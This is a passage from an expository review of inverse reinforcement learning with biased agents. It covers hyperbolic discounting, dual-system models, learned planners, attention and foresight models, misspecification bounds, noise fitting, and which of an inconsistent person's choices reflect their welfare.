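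Bellot and colleagues prove that the bounds also tighten if the system has correctly learned the effects of its decisions in several experimental settings and the observer has data from those settings. If the observer tells the system that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, past behaviour rules out nothing.

These bounds assume that the observer knows what the system is maximising. A system trained to improve recovery may instead maximise its own measure of health, which usually, but not always, agrees with recovery. Suppose the system's measure counts at least 90% of patients who recover as healthy. The range for the preference gap then widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the range widens to between −1 and 1, the largest differences possible, and the observer can't use past behaviour to predict which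 treatment the system will choose.

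## How do inverse reinforcement learning methods estimate reward and bias together?

To infer both an agent's reward and its bias from behaviour, an observer has to make assumptions about how the agent plans. Methods differ mainly in how much they assume. Some specify the type of bias in advance and estimate its strength. Others train a neural network to model the agent's planning.

### Temptation on the way to lunch

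In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman specify in advance which bias a person might have. They describe the person by five unknowns: rewards, beliefs, the strength of discounting k, the amount of random noise in choices, and the type of planner. The planner may not discount at all, or may discount hyperbolically and be either naive or sophisticated. The observer gives every combination of these unknowns a prior probability. A program then simulates each combination and calculates how likely it was to produce the observed path. Updating the probabilities by Bayes' rule gives a set of weighted explanations instead of a single answer.

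The simulated agents make Boltzmann-rational choices. The naive agent predicts its next choice by measuring delays from the present, while the sophisticated agent measures them from the time of that choice. Both agents allow for random errors in their own later choices, unlike Skalse and Abate's agents.

The main example is a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two identical branches of a doughnut chain. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be enjoyed at first and regretted later.

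We can illustrate what the route reveals with invented numbers. A doughnut gives 6 on arrival and −3 a step later, the café gives 0 and then 9, and k = 1. The near doughnut shop is 3 steps from the start. The short route to the café takes 6 steps and passes one step from the far doughnut shop at its halfway point. A longer route takes 7 steps and avoids both doughnut shops.

At the start, the café is worth 9/8 = 1.13 by the short route and 9/9 = 1 by the long one, and the near doughnut shop is worth 6/4 − 3/5 = 0.9. Halfway along the short route, the far doughnut shop is worth 6/2 − 3/3 = 2 and the café only 9/5 = 1.8.

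| Person | Route | Meal |
|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent, prefers doughnuts | Straight to the near doughnut shop | Doughnut |
| Naive hyperbolic | Towards the café, then aside to the far doughnut shop | Doughnut |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic | The long way round to the café | Vegetarian |
| Time-consistent, prefers the café | The short way to the café | Vegetarian |

The route distinguishes the first person from the second, but a record of their meals would not. Someone who just wanted a doughnut would have gone to the near shop, and someone who consistently preferred the café would have kept walking. The route also implies that the café's later reward for the naive person must be between 7.2 and 10. If it were lower, they would not have set out for the café, and if it were higher, they would have resisted the doughnut.

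Evans and colleagues report the same kind of inference from the naive person's route: either the noise is very high, or the person is naive and values the café somewhat more than the doughnut. Other explanations are possible if the observer doesn't assume that the person knows the town. The person may not know that the near doughnut shop is open, and someone who takes the long route may have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

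Repeated observations rule out some of these explanations but not others. Suppose the observer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the person is naive and a 90% chance that they love doughnuts and sometimes take a wrong turn. If the detour has a 30% chance of happening under the first explanation and a 2% chance under the second, the probability that the person is naive rises to 63% after one detour and 96% after two. But someone who wrongly believes the near shop is closed would make the same detour every day. To rule out that explanation, the observer has to tell the person the shop is open or assume they already know.

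Evans and colleagues compared the program's inferences with people's. They told 120 participants that the walker knew the town and showed them two earlier trips to the café. This group rated temptation, or the wish to avoid it, as the best explanation of the detours. Another 71 participants were not given this background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation, and the program also ranked temptation lower.

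In a third experiment, 50 people saw three trips, two of which ended with a doughnut. The program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the people thought so. A model without time inconsistency would have inferred a preference for doughnuts. The agreement is weak evidence for the method. With the reported margin of error of 7 points, the 54% is consistent with an even split, and the program's probability is a different quantity from the share of people who chose an answer. People's guesses also don't establish what a walker wants, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard.

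The program can identify rewards and biases together mainly because it considers only a few possible planners and assumes that rewards stay the same from trip to trip. It treats the paths as passive data, but the researchers designed the maps and varied them between trips. An observer who saw only walks with no doughnut shop on the way to the café would learn nothing about how the walker responds to temptation.

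### Two decision systems

A hyperbolic agent has a single reward function and discounts it inconsistently. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, instead gives the agent two reward functions, each with its own exponential discount factor. System 1 is fast and automatic, and system 2 is slow and deliberate. System 2 makes the final decision, but overriding system 1 has a cost. The agent chooses the action a that maximises

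r₂(a) − ψ[r₁(a*) − r₁(a)],

where a* is the best action for system 1 and ψ sets the cost of self-control.

In Peysakhovich's example, a doughnut is worth 1 to system 1 and −1 to system 2, while a kale smoothie is worth 0 and 1. If the agent eats immediately, the doughnut scores −1 and the kale 1 − ψ, so the agent chooses kale only if ψ is at most 2. If the agent chooses now but eats one step later, the limit rises to 2γ₂/γ₁, which is 3.3 when γ₁ = 0.6 and γ₂ = 0.99. An agent with ψ = 3 therefore chooses the doughnut when eating immediately but kale when eating one step later.

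Peysakhovich then placed a doughnut and a kale smoothie on a grid and simulated an agent with the same discount factors and ψ = 5. The agent walks around the doughnut to reach the kale when it starts in a far corner, but eats the doughnut when it starts close to it. Ordinary IRL can explain this only by giving the doughnut a positive reward. A machine that relied on this inference would offer the agent a doughnut rather than nothing, even though the agent's system 2 prefers nothing to the doughnut.

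The adapted method fits both reward functions by maximum likelihood. For each guess at the rewards, it computes the compromise between the two systems and then the probability of the observed steps, assuming that choices are Boltzmann-rational. With the right version of the model, it correctly inferred that only system 1 liked doughnuts.

The observer can learn about both systems from how an item's value changes with distance. In the version where system 1 correctly anticipates the agent's later actions, the agent maximises V₂ + ψV₁, where V₁ and V₂ are the discounted totals for the two systems. A doughnut t steps away is then worth −0.99ᵗ + 5 × 0.6ᵗ. This is 4 if the agent can have it immediately, 0.11 if it is three steps away and −0.31 if it is four steps away. An agent with a single exponential discount factor would never value the same item positively at one distance and negatively at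 another. If the observer knows both discount factors, the values at two distances give two equations, which yield r₂ = −1 and ψr₁ = 5. The observer can't separate ψ from r₁, and so can't tell a strong appetite from weak self-control.

In the other version, system 1 expects to choose every action from the next step onward. Each step away from the doughnut then carries a penalty proportional to the value system 1 expects to lose. That value is much smaller at a distance, so the agent stays well away from the doughnut, whereas an agent of the first kind passes just one step from it.

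Identification here depends on two different discount factors, and Peysakhovich gave the method their true values. The data were 50 simulated paths that could start anywhere on the grid. To get similar data from a person, an observer would have to arrange some of those starting points, for instance by putting a dieter next to a doughnut, which is an intervention on the dynamics. Even with these advantages, the likelihood was hard to maximise, and methods that improved it step by step got stuck on poor answers. Concluding that the agent doesn't want the doughnut also requires the normative assumption, which Peysakhovich states, that system 2's reward is the person's true one.

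### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid specifying the bias in advance. They represented the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward as inputs and returns a policy. The network is modelled on value iteration, a standard algorithm that repeatedly updates the value of each square from the values of its neighbours. The network performs ten rounds of updates but learns from data how value spreads between squares, so it can learn to plan in a biased way. Because the whole network is differentiable, gradient descent can adjust either the planner or the reward until the output matches the demonstrator's policy.

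In one version, the network first trains on 7,000 maps for which the observer knows both the demonstrator's reward and its policy. Because only the planner is unknown, the network learns to plan as the demonstrator does. The program then holds the planner fixed and, for each of 1,000 new maps, searches for the reward that would lead this planner to the observed policy.

The other version has no known rewards and assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. The network first learns to plan rationally by training on 7,000 simulated optimal agents. The method uses this planner to make an initial estimate of the rewards behind 8,000 biased policies, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together. The assumption of near-optimality affects only the starting point, but without it the method could settle on the negated reward.

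The demonstrators were simulated agents on 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. One agent was optimal and five were biased: a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic agent, an overconfident agent that underestimated the risk of slipping, and an underconfident one that overestimated it. Each of the six also had a noisy, Boltzmann-rational version. To score a method, Shah and colleagues planned optimally for the inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward this plan earned. The table averages their published scores over the two groups of demonstrators.

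| Method | Six without noise | Six with noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Planner and rewards learned together | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| The same, without the near-optimal start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 96% | 48% | 72% |

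On average, learning the planner beat both usual assumptions, optimality and Boltzmann rationality. But without noise it did no better than assuming optimality, even though five of the six demonstrators were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because a biased agent often still reaches the best square, and knowing that square is enough for a high score. The score is therefore a weak test of whether a method inferred the smaller rewards correctly. Learning the planner helped most clearly with the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, for which a planner learned from known rewards scored about 99% and the Boltzmann assumption about 76%.

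The last row shows how much using a network lowers the score. With an optimal demonstrator, exact value iteration scored 98%, while the learned planners scored between 86% and 89%. Ten rounds of updates may be too few for a grid this size, since a reward can be more than ten steps away. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias, and recommend a compromise between flexible learning and reliance on known human biases. Their conclusion fits the results for demonstrators without noise, but with noise the exact planner did far worse than the learned ones, probably because it made no allowance for random errors. The fairest comparison would be with an exact planner that allows for a suitable amount of noise, but the published results don't include one.

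When the program learned the planner and rewards together without the near-optimal start, it predicted an optimal demonstrator's actions on new maps with 72% accuracy, compared with 64% when it had that start. Yet its inferred rewards were almost useless. An observer who chose between the two versions by testing their predictions would therefore pick the one that inferred worse rewards.

Tasks with known rewards require an experiment, because the reward is unknown in ordinary records of behaviour. Someone has to set a task and make sure that the demonstrator pursues its goal. Reddy and colleagues used flags for this purpose in their Lunar Lander game. The demonstrator must also plan in the same way in the new tasks. The version with no known rewards can use passive data, but only if the demonstrator is close to optimal.

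### Drivers who overlook things

Several later methods combine a specific model of a human limitation with modern learning algorithms. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who notice only some of the objects around them. A driver first chooses which objects to attend to, then plans perfectly as if the others did not exist. Attending to an object carries a penalty of 1, so the driver tends to include it only if ignoring it would lead to a worse drive. A bias weight λ for each kind of object makes the driver more or less likely to notice objects of that kind.

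The method estimates these weights but takes the reward as known. Banerjee and colleagues leave estimating the reward to future work. The method resembles Shah and colleagues' program when that program trains on tasks with known rewards, except that it uses a few named weights instead of a network.

They first tested the method on a simple road with parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice. They simulated 1,000 drivers, each making 125 trips across 25 layouts. The method recovered the biases about ice and cones well but had more trouble with parked cars, because hitting a parked car carries a penalty of 100 and ends the trip, while the bias weights ranged only from −50 to 50. If ignoring a car would lead to a crash, even a driver with the strongest bias against noticing cars will almost always notice it, so the driver's behaviour provides little evidence about the weight.

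Banerjee and colleagues tested whether IRL could explain a driver who overlooks ice by inferring that the driver likes ice. They used 100 trips by a driver with a moderate bias. They gave IRL the true reward and let it fit a bonus for driving on ice, a separate bonus for ice between two cones, the discount factor and the amount of noise. The driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the best IRL model crossed mainly the first, drove more erratically and sometimes missed the destination. In that layout, no reward of the kind they allowed could reproduce the effect of the bias. A more flexible reward might have fitted better, so this doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

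The larger test used ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded real traffic. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, while a trained AI program drove the car under study. The 215 versions of this driver had different biases about which vehicles to notice, based on the vehicles' positions and movements. About 12 minutes of driving per version, split into 80 short trips, was enough to recover the biases reliably.

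The test therefore shows that the calculation works in realistic traffic, not that human drivers have these biases. It also used scenes in which the car had to merge, yield or change lanes, because overlooking a vehicle matters most there. Recordings of an empty motorway would provide much less evidence about attention.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model a user with limited memory who acts optimally on beliefs that forgetting has made inaccurate. Their program tracks the user's changing beliefs and estimates how quickly memory decays. In a simulated navigation task, it recovered the decay rate from fewer than 100 steps. The estimate depends on an explicit model of forgetting, so it could be wrong for a user who explored at random.

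### Patience and reward together

Discounting is relatively easy to estimate if the reward is known. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) estimates it from the times at which a person switches from one action to another. An optimal agent switches when the two actions are equally valuable, so the method searches for the discount parameters that make the two values as close as possible at the observed times. The data can come from passive observation, but the observer must already know the reward, which usually means that an experimenter has set the task.

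When the reward is also unknown, it may help to observe several people who share it. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) assume that experts have the same reward but different, unknown discount factors. They developed two algorithms that estimate the shared reward and each expert's discount factor. They also note that more rewards fit the experts' behavior when the discount factors are unknown.

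In the earlier exercise example, suppose two people have the same rewards for exercising (e) and for being fit (f), so their log-odds of exercising are e + γ₁f and e + γ₂f. An observer who doesn't know the discount factors has two equations and four unknowns. Each further person adds one equation and one unknown, so the observer remains two equations short. If an injury kept both people unfit whether or not they exercised, the observer could learn e from their behaviour and then work out the ratio of γ₁ to γ₂, but not how patient either person is. To learn that, the observer would need a task whose consequences arrive after several different delays.

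Some records of decisions are detailed enough to identify both patience and reward. *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) considers a client who continually decides how much to spend and how to invest the rest. Under assumptions about the market and the shape of the client's utility functions, these decisions identify both the utilities and the discounting scheme, up to harmless rescaling. Abbring and colleagues proved that choices contain no information about discounting when the utility of an action can differ freely between periods and situations. Here the client's utility functions are fixed, which is probably a large part of why the discounting can be identified. The data are passive, but the observer needs the client's complete decision rule and has to assume that the client follows it optimally.

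### How far ahead people plan

An agent with a limited planning depth stops calculating after a certain number of steps, whereas discounting only reduces the weight of distant rewards. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, estimate both planning depth and reward from the behaviour of real people. They cite earlier work on Google Maps, in which a model that planned only ten steps ahead predicted routes at least as well as one that planned without a limit. That work used the same depth throughout. Kim and colleagues let the depth vary with the situation, because people may look less far ahead under pressure.

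The method, a version of adversarial IRL, learns one reward and four policies. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for later rewards. Once these are trained, a separate network learns which mixture of the four policies best predicts the person's actions in each situation.

The data came from 52 people who guided a simulated pedestrian across a road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. The table shows how often each model's most likely action matched the person's action in episodes not used for training.

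| Model | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Mixture of depths fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of depths varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Allowing the depth to vary improved the predictions, though direct imitation remained the most accurate. The inferred rewards changed little. Their correlations with the rewards from standard adversarial IRL were about 0.75 and 0.86, not much lower than the correlations between repeated runs of the new method. The improvement therefore came mostly from a better model of the planner, so it isn't evidence that the method infers people's preferences more accurately.

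Identification requires assuming that a person has the same reward at every depth and that the four depths cover the ways people plan. The estimated depth is harder to interpret, because each policy also uses an estimate of the value beyond its planning window. If that estimate were perfect, all four policies would in principle learn to act alike, so the differences between them may partly reflect how the networks learned. The estimated reward has a similar problem, since Kang's argument about adversarial IRL suggests that with perfect training it would contain no information beyond the choice frequencies.

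Kim and colleagues looked for independent support in questionnaires. On the highway, people whose depth shifted more near another car scored higher on impulsivity, with a correlation of 0.42 after adjusting for their performance. But the measure of this shift agreed poorly between training runs, so the correlation needs replication. People who scored higher on anxiety varied their depth less when crossing the road, but this association was not statistically significant after the same adjustment.

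These data are passive because nobody arranged the traffic to separate depth from reward. Kim and colleagues propose an experiment to separate them by putting the same person under time pressure. If the estimated depth fell while the estimated reward stayed the same, that would be stronger evidence that the method measures foresight.

Another way to choose the data is to ask people for specific demonstrations. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot first learns from unguided demonstrations, in which people may neglect some features of the task. It then asks for more demonstrations in which people pay attention to the features it is still unsure about. The model assumes that the reward is the same in both sets but that people's rationality can differ by feature, so a feature they handled carelessly at first may still matter to them. The researchers set rationality high for the features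 the robot asks about and low for the others. The inference therefore depends on people attending to the requested features, and on the request not changing what they want. Someone asked to be careful about a feature may treat it as more important than they otherwise would.

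## How wrong is the inferred reward when the assumed bias is wrong?

Every method that estimates reward and bias together has to restrict the planners it considers, and no restriction fits people exactly. A small error in the assumed planner might cause a small error in the inferred reward or a large one. Researchers have proved theorems that seem to support each possibility.

### When one planner can stand in for another

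Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suppose that the observer assumes a planner f but the agent uses a planner g. With unlimited data, the observer infers a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R), where R is the agent's true reward. They call f robust to g if R′ is always equivalent to R. Two rewards are equivalent under their weaker standard if they make the same policies optimal, and under their stricter standard if they rank all policies in the same order.

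A Boltzmann-rational agent with λ = 2 and reward R behaves exactly like one with λ = 1 and reward 2R. Doubling a reward doesn't change what the agent prefers, so an observer who assumes the wrong λ still infers the right preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that all robustness to a wrong planner has this form. Suppose the observer assumes planner f, and would recover an equivalent reward if the agent used f. If the agent actually uses g, the inference is robust only when g acts as f would after a change to the reward that preserves the agent's preferences.

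| Assumed planner | Agents whose best policies the observer still finds | Agents whose full ranking the observer still finds |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any that take every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Boltzmann-rational with a different λ |
| Maximises reward plus an entropy bonus | Some, with no simple description | The same kind with a different weight on the bonus |

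The Boltzmann assumption therefore works for many biases, if the agent still takes the best action more often than any other. The naive hyperbolic gym-goer fails this condition because it exercises only 27% of the time at the gym door, although exercising is best for an agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9.

No planner in the table is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In the earlier exercise example, a person with γ = 0.9 exercises on 80% of days, so e + 0.9f = 1.39, where e is the reward for exercising and f the reward for a day of being fit. An observer who thinks γ is 0.91 will accept any pair for which e + 0.91f = 1.39, including f = 200 and e = −180.61. With the person's real discount factor, that pair makes exercise worth −180.61 + 180 = −0.61, so a machine that relied on these values would advise the person to rest.

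Assuming the wrong dynamics causes a similar problem. Suppose a session has a 50% chance of making someone fit, and the person gets an extra reward of x if it does and −x if it doesn't. These rewards cancel on average and don't affect the person's choices. An observer who thinks the chance is 51% will believe that the rewards add 0.02x to the value of a session, which is a lot if x is large.

### How large the error can be

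In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would give a reward with similar optimal policies, but left the question for later work. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee this.

To measure the distance between two rewards, they remove whatever cannot affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping, then rescale both rewards to the same length and halve the distance between them. The result is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. If the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, an error below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the rescaled rewards.

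The exercise example shows how a tiny error in γ can have this effect. With an assumed γ of 0.91, the observer's advice is wrong only if f is above 139, and with 0.901, only if f is above about 1,390. When the error is smaller, the rewards must be larger for the advice to be wrong, but the theorem puts no limit on their size.

Skalse and Abate left open whether a similar result holds for hyperbolic discounting. Their 2025 theorems suggest that it does, at least in episodic environments, because they give pairs of indistinguishable rewards like those used in the proof for exponential agents.

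Their most general result concerns small errors in the policy. For any planner whose choices vary continuously with the reward, two nearly identical policies can come from almost opposite rewards. For example, someone who slightly prefers exercise, with log-odds of 0.01, exercises 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference exercises 49.75% of the time. Even an observer who assumes the right planner therefore has no guarantee of inferring a reward close to the true one if they estimate the policy from a finite sample. This result is less worrying than it sounds, because rescaling the rewards hides how little is at stake. A person who barely prefers exercise loses almost nothing by resting.

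### When the error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They study an observer who describes the reward with parameters θ and picks the values that make the recorded actions most probable. They measure the planner's error by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

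Their first theorem shows that in any task with continuous actions, and for any finite set of demonstrations, some demonstrator acts almost exactly as the observer assumes, yet the observer infers a reward whose squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible.

In one example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether they like high or low numbers. The observer sees them pick 1 and infers that they like high numbers. But the person may like low numbers and greatly overvalue a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is narrow enough, they hardly ever choose from it, so their behaviour is almost the same as the assumed planner's. The observer goes wrong because the only recorded choice falls inside the interval. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the bias has to affect exactly the actions that appear in the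 data.

Their second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that each action's probability is strongly log-concave in θ. Roughly, this means if raising θ makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. The expected squared error in θ is then at most 2D/c, where D is the average divergence over the states the person visits and c measures how sharply the choices depend on θ.

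Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla satisfies the condition if making chocolate better never makes them switch to vanilla. But ordinary planning can violate it. Hong and colleagues give an example with nine squares in which going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

They also derive a limit on D for myopia, which they model as a discount factor that is too low. The limit is proportional to the error in γ, but it can be too loose to be useful. In their grid simulations, the agent has five actions, the largest reward is 3 and γ is 0.98. If the person's γ is really 0.97, the limit on D is 500. The squared error in θ could not exceed 4 in those simulations anyway, so the theorem gives a tighter limit only if c is above 250. The evidence that errors are small in practice comes from the simulation results.

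The experiments used three grids of 8 × 4 squares with lava, a distant goal worth 3 and a nearer stopping place worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time. The observer knew everything about the reward except the goal's value, which it estimated between 1 and 4, and assumed that the demonstrator was noisily optimal. Myopic demonstrators favoured the stopping place. Others underestimated how often moves went astray, so they headed for the goal even when the route was dangerous. With both biases, the error in the goal's value grew less than proportionally with the divergence between assumed and actual behaviour. The divergence also predicted this error better than the size of the mistaken belief did, because the same mistake changed behaviour more in some grids than in others.

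Hong and colleagues then collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. They treated this program as the true human planner and created a series of models for the observer by mixing it in increasing proportions with a near-optimal planner. The more of the human planner the observer's model contained, the more accurately the observer inferred where the player was trying to land. This was an easy test, because the last model in the series was the true planner itself and the observer had to infer only one number.

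### Why the two results are compatible

Skalse and Abate look for a guarantee that covers every possible reward, while Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine θ uniquely, and most of their simulations involve a single unknown number. In the exercise example, a wrong discount factor does less harm when only one number is unknown. If the observer knows that e = −2 and only has to find f, the estimate of f is 3.76 with the true discount factor of 0.9 and 3.72 with the wrong one of 0.91. When both e and f were unknown, the same mistake could reverse the observer's advice.

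Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may remove their counterexamples. In the extreme case where only one transition has a reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal, so getting it wrong does no harm. But if the true reward doesn't satisfy the restriction, the restriction can introduce a larger error than the small planner error it protects against. For example, if e is really −5, the person values a day of fitness at 7.1, and an observer who fixes e at −2 will be wrong by almost half, even with the correct discount factor.

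The papers also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between parameters. Skalse and Abate criticise this measure because it can be large for two rewards that represent the same preferences and tiny for two that represent opposite ones. Their objection is fair when the rewards can have any scale, but it matters less when θ is the value of a goal measured against a known reward of 1, as in the grids.

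A system designer can use the hopeful result if a few well-chosen quantities describe what the person wants. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on their limit when its conditions fail could lead to catastrophically bad inferences without anyone noticing.

### Treating a bias as noise

An observer can learn more from short-sighted behaviour than from rational behaviour, as with the optimism described earlier. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a person can take a detour around a hole to reach a reward of 4, or go to a nearer reward worth either 0 or 1. A rational person takes the detour in both cases, so their route doesn't reveal what the nearer reward is worth. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes to the nearer reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so the observer can infer its value from their route.

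This helps only an observer who knows that the person is short-sighted. An observer who assumes that the person is rational apart from random errors will conclude that the nearer reward can't be worth much less than 4, because otherwise the person would probably have taken the detour.

The same effect appeared in a simulation of drivers changing lanes, with four equally likely rewards. Identifying a driver's reward takes ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats of information. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead revealed only 0.004 nats, because they merged between the same two cars whatever their reward was. Drivers who planned three steps ahead revealed 0.70 nats, because they went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

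In 20 small, randomly generated decision problems, seven of the eight departures from rationality tested made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did, when each was set to its best strength. Many other strengths made inference harder. When the observer treated the biased agents as merely noisy, its inferences could be worse than its initial guess before seeing any behaviour.

However, an approximate model of the bias was often enough. In many cases the observer did better by assuming the right type of bias at the wrong strength than by assuming noise. Mistaking a short planning horizon for a low discount factor, or the reverse, was also better than assuming noise. These results are averages over a limited set of rewards, not guarantees for every reward, so they don't conflict with Skalse and Abate's theorem about discount factors.

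### Fitting the amount of noise

An observer who has no model of the bias can at least estimate how noisy the person is. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) do this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* by first giving people tasks with known rewards and finding the λ that best explains their answers. When simulated people were very noisy, using this fitted λ gave much better results than setting λ to 1.

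Skalse and Abate's theorem implies that a wrong λ does no harm, but it assumes unlimited data, which they list as a limitation in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023). Ghosal and colleagues' observer infers the reward from only five answers, so a single mistake can matter a great deal. If someone chooses an option worth 1 less to them than the alternative, that choice has a probability of 27% under the true reward with λ = 1, but only 0.7% with λ = 5. An observer who overestimates λ may therefore reject the true reward because of one mistake. With λ = 0.1 the probability is 48%, so the observer learns little from the choice but isn't misled. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend underestimating λ when in doubt.

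Fitting λ also helped with some systematic biases. It improved the inferred rewards for simulated people who were myopic or who cared mostly about the best moment of an experience, but not for optimists, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The best λ was similar across rewards for a myopic person but varied for an optimist, so a value fitted to an optimist on practice tasks could be wrong for the task of interest.

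Using a single λ for different kinds of feedback can also fail. People may find it easy to say which of two routes is better but hard to demonstrate the better one by steering a robot along it. If an observer uses the same λ for both, it will trust the demonstrations too much or the comparisons too little, and it may ask for the wrong kind of feedback. In one simulation where comparisons were much more reliable than demonstrations, using the right λ for each was particularly important for choosing what to ask.

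Ghosal and colleagues tested this on seven people, who compared routes and demonstrated them with deliberately slippery controls. Fitting λ separately for each kind of feedback improved inference from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The improvement was especially large when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request. Seven people are too few to show how much λ varies in general, and the method works only if people pursue an assigned goal as they would their own.

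### Why good predictions are not enough

In some of Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, the noise model could reproduce a very myopic person's choices almost exactly, but it could do so about equally well with many different rewards. The inferred reward was therefore worse than it would have been with the right model of the bias. Similarly, the version of Shah and colleagues' network that was better at predicting behaviour inferred almost useless rewards.

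Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans explained the general difficulty in a 2017 essay, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Machine learning is good at predicting observable quantities, but this gives less assurance that it infers unobserved ones, such as preferences, correctly. Testing a model on new data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because a wrong reward and a wrong planner can still compensate for each other.

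Extending the exercise example shows when changing the environment can expose the error. As before, the person has γ = 0.9 and present bias with β = 0.6, and values a day of fitness at 10. An observer who ignores the bias infers a value of 6. If the reward for exercising is −4, both accounts give log-odds of 1.4 that the person exercises. The table shows how often the person exercises and what the observer predicts. In the last row, the person makes a binding decision a day ahead, with the same amount of randomness in the choice.

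| Circumstances | What the person does | What the observer predicts |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original record | 80% | 80% |
| An injury keeps them unfit | 2% | 2% |
| They must decide a day ahead | 94% | 78% |

The injury changes behaviour greatly, but the observer's wrong model still predicts it perfectly because exercise no longer has a future benefit to discount. Having the agent decide a day ahead exposes the error because β then discounts the effort and the benefit equally. A successful prediction in a new environment is therefore good evidence for the inferred reward only if rival explanations would have predicted something else.

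A failed prediction shows that the model is wrong but doesn't identify which part. The observer might explain the 94% by adding present bias to the model, or by supposing that people enjoy sessions more when they have booked them. The payment for each day of fitness described earlier would help decide between these explanations, because only present bias would weaken its effect.

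## Which of an inconsistent agent's choices show what it prefers?

Suppose the experiments have worked, and an observer knows a person's utility function, β and δ exactly. The observer can then predict both what the person will plan and what they will do. If the plan and the action differ, anyone who wants to help the person still has to decide which to follow.

In a lecture, Laibson (2018) describes a person choosing an amount of effort e, which brings an immediate disutility of ½e² and a later benefit of e, with δ = 1. When they plan in advance, β applies equally to the disutility and the benefit, so they maximise β(e − ½e²) and choose e = 1. In the moment, β applies only to the benefit, so they maximise βe − ½e² and choose e = β. If e is hours at the gym and β = 0.6, the person plans to exercise for an hour but stops after 36 minutes.

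Suppose a friend could hold them to the plan. If we judge by their preferences when they made the plan, the hour is worth 0.50 and the shorter session 0.42 (leaving out the common factor β), so the friend should step in. If we judge by their preferences in the moment, the hour is worth 0.10 and the shorter session 0.18, so the friend should leave them alone. By either standard, following the other one loses 0.08, so we can't choose between them by asking which mistake would be worse.

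### Treating present bias as an error

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, recommend judging a person's welfare by "long-run utility", which means setting β to 1. On this view, the gym-goer prefers the hour, and the 36 minutes are a lapse. They acknowledge that economists have not agreed on a criterion, but expect this one to prevail. In *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, they apply the same idea to policy, proposing taxes on goods that people overconsume and "sin licences" that lead people to decide in advance how much they will consume.

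One argument for the long-run criterion is that the person prefers the hour on every day before the session and changes their mind only on the day itself. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, find two problems with counting days like this. First, the result depends on what we count, since people may face immediate choices more often than advance ones. Second, people may judge best in a rare situation. For instance, they may understand their needs most accurately when those needs are immediate.

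Another argument is that some people pay to bind themselves, which seems to show which choice they endorse. But as Bernheim and Rangel point out, any choice about which choice should count has to come before the moment in question. Like the plan, it is made in advance, so it isn't neutral evidence for favoring the plan over the choice made in the moment. For example, a person who buys a binding gym contract has foreseen the conflict and chosen the plan.

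### Ranking options only where choices agree

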